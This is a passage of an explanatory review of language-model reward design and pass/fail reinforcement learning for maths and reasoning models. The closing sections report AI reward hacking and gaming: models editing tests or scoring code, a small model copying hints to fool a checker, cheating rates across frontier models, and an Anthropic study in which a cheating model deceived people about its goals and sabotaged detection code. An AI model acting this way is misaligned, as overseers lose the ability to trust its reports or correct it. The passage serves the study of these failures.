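By October 2026, when the BIRD paper appeared, researchers had published many variations on Eureka. Some keep a population of rewards and combine them, some search a branching tree of revisions, and others have a second model criticise the results. Each paper used its own language models, training procedures and tasks, so their scores were hard to compare. BIRD rebuilt 14 methods within one program and compared six of them on up to 21 simulated robot tasks.

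REvolve, which keeps several separate groups of rewards and combines the better ones, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. RDA did best on the fourth, which used a humanoid robot. No other method consistently beat the rest. CARD trained only about a tenth as many policies as the others and did worse, but by less than the researchers expected.

They also tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in up to three methods, over nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

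- showing the language model the last four turns of its exchange with the system
- giving it a summary of the results instead of the full record
- using task success as the fitness
- evaluating each policy at the point in training when it earned the most from its own reward.

The remaining 26 showed no clear benefit. They included giving the model the environment's source code, adding general advice on writing rewards, and keeping a larger population of candidates. Some may have benefits too small to detect with nine tasks, or may help only in particular settings.

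The researchers then modified RDA one choice at a time, trying 24 versions on four tasks. The resulting method and a close variant ranked first and second across all 21 tasks, and kept those places when the researchers left out the tasks used for development. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, so the ranking might differ with another language model.

### Sparse, human-written and model-written rewards

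In several 2026 papers, researchers trained agents on the same tasks with sparse, human-written and model-written rewards. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduced RDA and tested it on 12 tabletop tasks, such as inserting a peg or a charger. Chang and colleagues used six tasks with a range of robots. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is the score with the sparse reward and 1 is the score with the human-written reward.

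| Tasks | Sparse reward | Human-written dense reward | Eureka | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks, success rate | 17% | 74% | 87% | 90% (RDA) |
| 6 robot tasks, rescaled score | 0 | 1 | 1.46 | 2.49 (R²E) |

On the tabletop tasks, replacing the sparse reward with any dense one mattered much more than who wrote the dense reward. RDA was the only method that learned to plug in the charger, the hardest task in the set.

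The average of 2.49 overstates how well R²E did on most tasks. On a task with a cabinet, the human-written reward scored only 0.12 and R²E's scored 1.00, which counts as 8.1 after rescaling. Without that task, R²E's average is about 1.36 and Eureka's about 1.13, so model-written rewards still score higher than human-written ones on average, but by a modest margin.

Wang and colleagues used grid worlds whose only original reward is for finishing. They had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write a reward in one attempt or revise it up to three times after short training runs. They also tested RND, the exploration bonus from the experiments on Montezuma's Revenge. The table shows success rates on four of their nine grid worlds.

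| Grid world | Original sparse reward | Model-written, one attempt | Model-written, revised | Human-written | Exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% | 0.1% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 6.1% |

DoorKey and KeyCorridor have clear intermediate steps, such as picking up a key, and extra rewards for these steps helped a lot. In LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent mainly has to find its way, and it already succeeded fairly often with the sparse reward. Every added reward, including those written by people, lowered the average success rate in these two environments.

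Some model-written rewards failed in a familiar way. One for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, so the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues call this "reward flooding" because the many small rewards outweigh the reward for finishing.

Their system looks for signs of this, such as a high reward with little success, and describes the likely fault to the language model. On KeyCorridor, the success rate was 11.5% when the model received only the training results and a request to improve the reward. It rose to 70.7% when the instructions also listed common mistakes, and to 86.7% with the full diagnosis. The last difference could be due to chance, so how much the diagnosis helps is less clear.

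In a stricter test, the prompt for the first attempt included the same list of mistakes and a full description of the game. Revision then had no statistically reliable advantage with any of three language models on either of two tasks. Much of the improvement in the table may therefore come from better instructions rather than feedback.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Automating the design of R still leaves the designer to choose F. If F leaves out something important, a search over rewards will select policies that ignore it.

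Lee and colleagues describe a task in which a humanoid robot had to walk behind a package, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka's fitness score depended only on whether the package arrived, and its robot learned to throw the package there. The figures that Eureka gives its language model showed no sign of a problem.

RDA instead uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The model splits the instruction into smaller steps, scores each step from frames of the robot's attempts and describes what went wrong. In one round, the robot was pushing the package with its torso. The model identified the weak contact from the hands and changed the code so that the reward for moving the package depended on the hand with less contact. If one hand's contact scores 0.8 and the other's 0.1, the robot now receives a tenth of the reward for pushing.

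Early in the search on this task, the robot learned to deliver the package, but its behaviour matched the instruction poorly, scoring 0.30 out of 1. By the end of the search the score had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka's robots completed the tasks slightly more often.

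These scores came from another vision-language model, so they favour a method that designs its rewards to satisfy such a model. BIRD found that its own vision-language judge was least accurate on the policies with the highest benchmark scores. This kind of feedback may therefore become less useful for choosing between policies as they improve.

Two of the BIRD researchers also watched 257 clips of trained robots without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the robot had done the task and, for most clips, rated how natural its behaviour looked.

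In the walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the two raters, both authors, judged all nine unnatural. Two people are too few to settle what counts as natural, and they agreed only moderately on the other tasks. Still, the humanoid clips were hardly borderline, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

Training sometimes produces odd movements even under a sound reward, so the researchers checked the reward by writing two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the best trained policies, which shows that the benchmark itself gives high rewards to behaviour that isn't walking or crawling. For walking, the reward combines an upright posture, a speed close to one metre per second and low effort, and a robot that hops backwards can satisfy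 all three.

Most of the methods in this comparison used the benchmark's reward as their fitness measure on these tasks, so they were searching for rewards that would produce high scores on a faulty test. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with the racing boat.

Another task was to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause severe pain. Like the torques in the 2017 robot tasks, the force doesn't show on video. On the caregiving tasks, including this one, the raters often gave higher marks than the benchmark did because they couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target.

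People can correct some faults that they can see and describe. Ma and colleagues had a person watch Eureka's humanoid run and write comments for GPT-4 in place of the automatic figures. GPT-4 then wrote a reward that produced a slower but steadier run, and most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred that run to the one that had scored best.

Describing the whole goal in advance seems to be less effective. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave a language model extremely detailed descriptions of the reward they wanted for setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and driving on a highway. The reward functions it wrote often ranked outcomes no more accurately than those it wrote without these descriptions.

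Their alternative has language models choose a few measurable quantities, such as the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the restrictions. It then estimates each quantity's weight from comparisons between invented outcomes. This produced more accurate rewards without training any policies. The comparisons came from a known reward function or a language model, so the experiments don't show how well people would make these judgments.

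## Language models on maths problems they never solve

Developers train language models on maths problems with a very simple reward. A program called a *checker*, or verifier, compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The language model is the agent, and each action is its choice of the next *token* (a word or part of a word). An episode is one complete solution, often thousands of tokens long.

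A solution that goes wrong only in its last line gets the same reward of 0 as one that makes no sense. A model working on a problem it can't yet solve is therefore in much the same position as a Hopper that gets a reward only for completing a backflip.

### Eight attempts at the same problem

The most common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. PPO trains a second neural network to predict the reward. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt gets a score called its *advantage*:

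advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose one of eight attempts is right. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed, as *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

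If the model has a chance p of solving the problem in one attempt, the share of eight-attempt groups that contain both a success and a failure is 1 − (1 − p)^8 − p^8.

| Chance of success in one attempt | Groups of eight that produce an update |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model writes about 1,000 solutions for each right one. Larger groups of solutions are more likely to include a right answer. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that at a success rate of 10%, 18.5% of groups of 16 contain no right answer, compared with 43% of groups of eight. But the model has to write more solutions to fill a larger group, so the average number it writes per right answer stays the same. Developers can save some effort by allotting fewer attempts to easy problems. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to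 Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) shows that easy problems get more attempts than they need when every problem has the same budget.

According to *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), developers routinely discard tasks that a model always or never solves. This saves computing time, but the model then cannot learn from the problems it never solves, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

### Pretraining as a head start

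Pretraining on text narrows a language model's search, just as a vague idea of the right door narrows the search for a robot in the corridor. Suppose a solution is 100 tokens long and the model chooses from 100,000 tokens at each step. There are 10^500 possible sequences, so random choices would almost never produce a solution. A pretrained model that picks an acceptable token 99% of the time would write a flawless solution in about 37% of its attempts.

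If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, it writes a flawless 1,000-token solution only once in about 23,000 attempts, because the probabilities multiply. This estimate is too pessimistic for models that correct their own mistakes, but it shows why a model that does well on short problems can fail completely on long ones. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes groups of attempts without a single success as the central difficulty in training agents for hard tasks with many steps.

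Zhu and colleagues found that a pass/fail reward helped video models with mazes but not with FlowFree, which shows how much the starting point matters. Doubling the earlier phase of training, in which the models imitated worked solutions, raised the success rate on mazes by about three percentage points but left the rate on FlowFree almost unchanged.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast between two logic tasks, using a language model with eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. Before training, the model failed all 16 attempts at every puzzle in Arrow Maze, and GRPO failed entirely on that task. On the other task, the model solved fewer than a fifth of the puzzles at least once in 16 attempts, but GRPO could train it normally.

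### When a correct ranking teaches slowly

Larger groups would not solve the whole problem. Razin and colleagues prove that training can be slow even if the training procedure knows the exact gradient, which would take infinitely many attempts to measure. For the average reward to rise by a given amount, training must last at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance here is the variance of the untrained model's rewards on each problem, averaged over the training problems. For a pass/fail reward, it is 0.25 if the model solves every problem half the time and about 0.001 if it solves every problem 0.1% of the time. The minimum training time is about six times longer for the harder problems. Actual training can take much longer, especially when most groups produce no update.

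The proof builds on an earlier result that the gradient shrinks along with the variance. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, as they do on a long chain of squares, so the gradient can't quickly grow again.

The formula doesn't include how accurately the reward ranks outputs. Suppose a model nearly always writes one of two answers, a decent one and a poor one. A reward model that scores them 0.501 and 0.500 ranks them correctly but separates them by only 0.001. Another scores them 1 and 0 but misranks hundreds of answers that the model almost never writes. The second reward model is far less accurate overall, but the model learns to write the decent answer much faster with it. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow compared with training with a very inaccurate one. In their experiments with models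 of up to eight billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward could work better than training on the true one if the imperfect reward had a higher variance.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and ask which errors in a reward do any harm. In the simplest version of their analysis, the model's preference for an output grows at a rate of

probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

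An error in an output's reward usually does no harm if the model almost never produces that output, because the low probability keeps the error's effect on training small, or if the reward is below average anyway. A high reward for a bad output can cause reward hacking, and even a moderately inflated reward can slow learning.

Rewarding a mediocre output less than it deserves can help a model learn. Suppose a model's solutions are wrong 89.9% of the time, half right 10% of the time and fully right 0.1% of the time, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.051. The model's preference for each kind of solution grows at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That rate is 0.1 × 0.449, or 0.045, for half-right solutions and 0.001 × 0.949, or 0.00095, for right ones. The model will soon write mostly half-right solutions, and Shang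 and colleagues prove that it can stay stuck like this for an arbitrarily long time. If half-right solutions get a reward of 0 instead, the preference for right ones grows no faster at first, but the model no longer gets stuck on half-right ones.

Partial credit can therefore do harm when a model is much more likely to be partly right than fully right. Yet it helped Zhu and colleagues' model with FlowFree. The proofs cover a simple policy facing a single problem, whereas a large network can use what it learns from part of a solution to find the rest. Partial credit probably works best when partial solutions lead to complete ones, as correctly drawn paths do in FlowFree.

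It can also be hard to tell from the reward whether partial credit is working. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs and prove them correct, using a reward with separate stages for building the program and verifying it. The average reward on problems kept out of training rose from 0.022 to 0.581. According to the paper, this increase alone doesn't show that the model got better at verification.

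### Hard problems for a small model

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) studied the problems that developers tend to discard. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, and called a problem *hard* if the model failed all 128 attempts, each up to about 32,000 tokens long. The long limit matters because a model may fail an easier problem just by running out of tokens.

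Many of the problems that the model "never solves" are probably very difficult for it rather than impossible. When Qu and colleagues tested the untrained model on them again, 0.57% of its attempts were right. A problem with that success rate has a 48% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts.

They trained the model with GRPO, using eight attempts per problem. Ordinary training on 256 hard problems alone raised the success rate on them to 13.6%. In a test with a single hard problem, the model often received no reward until it happened to succeed once, and then learned quickly.

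Several standard ways to improve exploration did no better. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varying its tokens, made the model's output more and more random without increasing the number of hard problems it could solve. Varying the next token is a poor way to come up with a new approach to a maths problem. Letting the training procedure take larger steps after rare successes also made the output more random, and the model didn't solve more problems.

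Qu and colleagues then tried rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts, to encourage different approaches, but results got worse. This reward is still 0 if every attempt fails. If one succeeds, the method also gives the failures some credit to keep the attempts varied, so the successful attempt stands out less.

Adding easier problems to training, in the hope of teaching skills that the hard ones require, can slow learning on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues added 256 problems that the model already solved about 30% of the time. After training, it solved the hard problems in only 8.2% of attempts, and in only 2.2% when about 1,000 easy problems were added. They attribute this to *ray interference*, a tendency of training to improve performance where the model already earns rewards, at the expense of other tasks that share the same network. When they trained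 the model on one easy and one hard problem from unrelated topics, it learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone.

### Giving away the beginning

Their own method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), gives the model the start of a solution, usually one written by a person:

1. Try several beginnings of different lengths and find the shortest one from which the untrained model succeeds at least once.
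2. Give the model the problem and this beginning, and ask it to study the partial solution and complete it.
3. Train it on equal numbers of problems with and without the beginning, rewarding only a correct final answer.

This resembles starting a game of Montezuma's Revenge near the key, but the beginning stays the same length throughout training. The table shows how often the trained model solved the hard problems without help.

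| Training problems | Right in one attempt, GRPO | Right in one attempt, POPE | Right within 16 attempts, GRPO | Right within 16 attempts, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 36.4% |

POPE mainly protected progress on hard problems when training also included easy ones. With only hard problems, it improved the single-attempt rate by just two points. The table covers problems from the training set. On new problems from HMMT 2025, a difficult maths competition, the models trained with about 1,000 easy problems solved 37.0% with GRPO and 40.5% with POPE. On AIME 2025, an easier competition, both solved about 62%.

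Training the model to copy the full human solutions worked far worse, and the model then solved only 2.0% of the hard problems. Qu and colleagues think the reasoning in human solutions is so different from the model's that copying it disrupts the model's own reasoning.

Help with the beginning of a solution carries over to problems without it because the model often goes back over earlier steps as it works. While completing a given beginning, it therefore also practises reasoning it could have started itself. To test this explanation, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the beginning. As they had predicted, it solved more problems with the beginning but fewer without it.

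The beginning of a solution doesn't always have to be good. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) used beginnings written by weaker models. Training on them helped even though most gave no real guidance or pointed the wrong way. The paper attributes this benefit to the unfamiliar situations they put the model in. The method in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of the beginning during training, so that problems stay neither too easy nor too hard as the model improves.

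Shi and colleagues' method needs only the final answer to each problem. They give that answer to a slowly updated copy of the model, prompt the copy to explain how to reach it, and keep the explanations that end with the correct answer. The model then attempts the problem without help. At each token, training shifts the model's probabilities towards those of the copy, whose input includes the explanation. The model can therefore learn even from a failed attempt. On Arrow Maze, where GRPO had failed entirely, the method produced large and steady improvement. On chemistry questions, it raised the model's score from 41.5% to 82.9%, while GRPO reached 73.9%. It also gave the best chemistry results at every model size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

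### Do larger models learn anything new?

Researchers disagree about whether pass/fail training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. They usually test this by giving the trained and untrained models many attempts at each problem. If the untrained model eventually solves everything the trained one does, training has mainly reduced the number of attempts needed.

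*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) lists evidence on both sides and gives its verdict in its subtitle, "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach". Training can also make a model fail on problems it could solve before. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) found that these losses were concentrated on problems the untrained model solved only rarely. The groups of answers sampled during training often included no correct answers to these problems, so correct answers were not reinforced while training changed the rest of the model's behaviour. Zhou reduced the losses by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such problems.

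Some apparent gains and losses from training come from how researchers run the test. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out that untrained models often write longer answers, so a tight length limit cuts off more of them. Even when the limit was long enough, the paper found that training could have opposite effects on similar problems. An untrained model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

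The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add something new comes from a larger model. *AuXSpec* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 27-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from examples, to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. It solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before.

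The earlier version might have solved some of those 33 with more attempts, since its gap with the trained model was shrinking as the number of attempts grew. But for any practical purpose the trained model could do more, because it solved more problems in eight attempts than the earlier version did in 256. Neither version solved the remaining ten problems. A larger model fails every attempt on fewer problems, but a model of any size gets no reward to learn from on problems where all its attempts fail.

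### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A reward based only on the final answer is underspecified because it is the same for sound reasoning, a lucky guess and cheating. In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues proposed learning an additional reward that favoured some successful attempts over others. They adjusted this reward based on how well the resulting agent did on questions it hadn't trained on, where lucky strategies tend to fail. This raised accuracy by 1.2% and 2.4% on two standard tests of answering questions from tables.

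Luck matters most on hard problems. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random is right 0.1% of the time, so a success rate of 0.1% doesn't show that it can solve the problem. Multiple-choice questions make this worse, because a model that guesses among four options gets a mixture of right and wrong answers in 90% of groups of eight attempts. Those groups produce updates, but the updates reinforce whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess.

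Shi and colleagues give an example from a multiple-choice question about the mass of a molecule. The model trained with GRPO counted the atoms inconsistently and chose an answer that didn't match its own calculation. A model trained on its own successful solutions got the formula wrong, and its result happened to match one of the wrong options. With slightly different options, a mistake like that could have earned a reward.

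### A checker that reads two digits

A checker can also accept a wrong answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a small example in which a model had to replace a row of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and mistakes in the earlier ones, so the model could earn the reward by copying it.

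The half-billion-parameter model first learned from examples to produce a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the checker would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Both kinds of accepted answer earn 1, so the reward doesn't favour copying. Moya and colleagues show mathematically how copying can still take over. The larger the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the more each update reinforces wrong answers. A change that makes right answers more likely can also make wrong but accepted ones more likely, if the two are similar enough. In a simpler simulation, when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness kept improving. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

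They also prove that no program can detect the problem from the training record alone. If the checker has accepted 1,000 answers, the record would contain the same answers and rewards whether all 1,000 were right or 300 were wrong. The proof doesn't rule out detection by someone who judges the answers independently, because that judgement adds information that isn't in the record.

Moya and colleagues therefore added *audits*, which check whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method makes the wrong answers found by audits less likely, and adjusts each update so that the overall acceptance rate keeps rising as before. The model was then correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The model was small and the hint made cheating unusually easy, so these figures don't show how many audits a large model would need.

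Checker errors are especially dangerous on problems that a model can't solve. If seven attempts fail and the eighth passes by exploiting a checker error, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a genuine solution would have had. Training can then reinforce only the exploit, because there are no genuine solutions to reinforce.

### Models that exploit their tests

Large models do find such tricks in programming tasks, where the checker is usually a set of automated tests. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reported that leading models changed the tests or the scoring code, or found an existing answer that the scoring used. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every leading model it tested exploited flaws in some of the tasks, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially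 increased how often models did this.

Developers sometimes test whether a model cheats by giving it programming problems that it can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% on such problems, or 20.0% when the model was told not to cheat. The corresponding rates for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were 45.0% and 37.5%.

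A model that learns to cheat on tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to deceive people about its goals and tried to sabotage research code meant to detect such behaviour. Strict warnings against cheating made this wider misbehaviour worse, and Anthropic reduced it by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was allowed.

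Cheating rates vary widely between models. In late 2026, the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rates suggest that developers can train a capable model that rarely cheats, at least in situations like those tested. But Gray Swan warns that an agent may have many chances to cheat in a day's work, so even a low rate can add up to frequent dishonesty.
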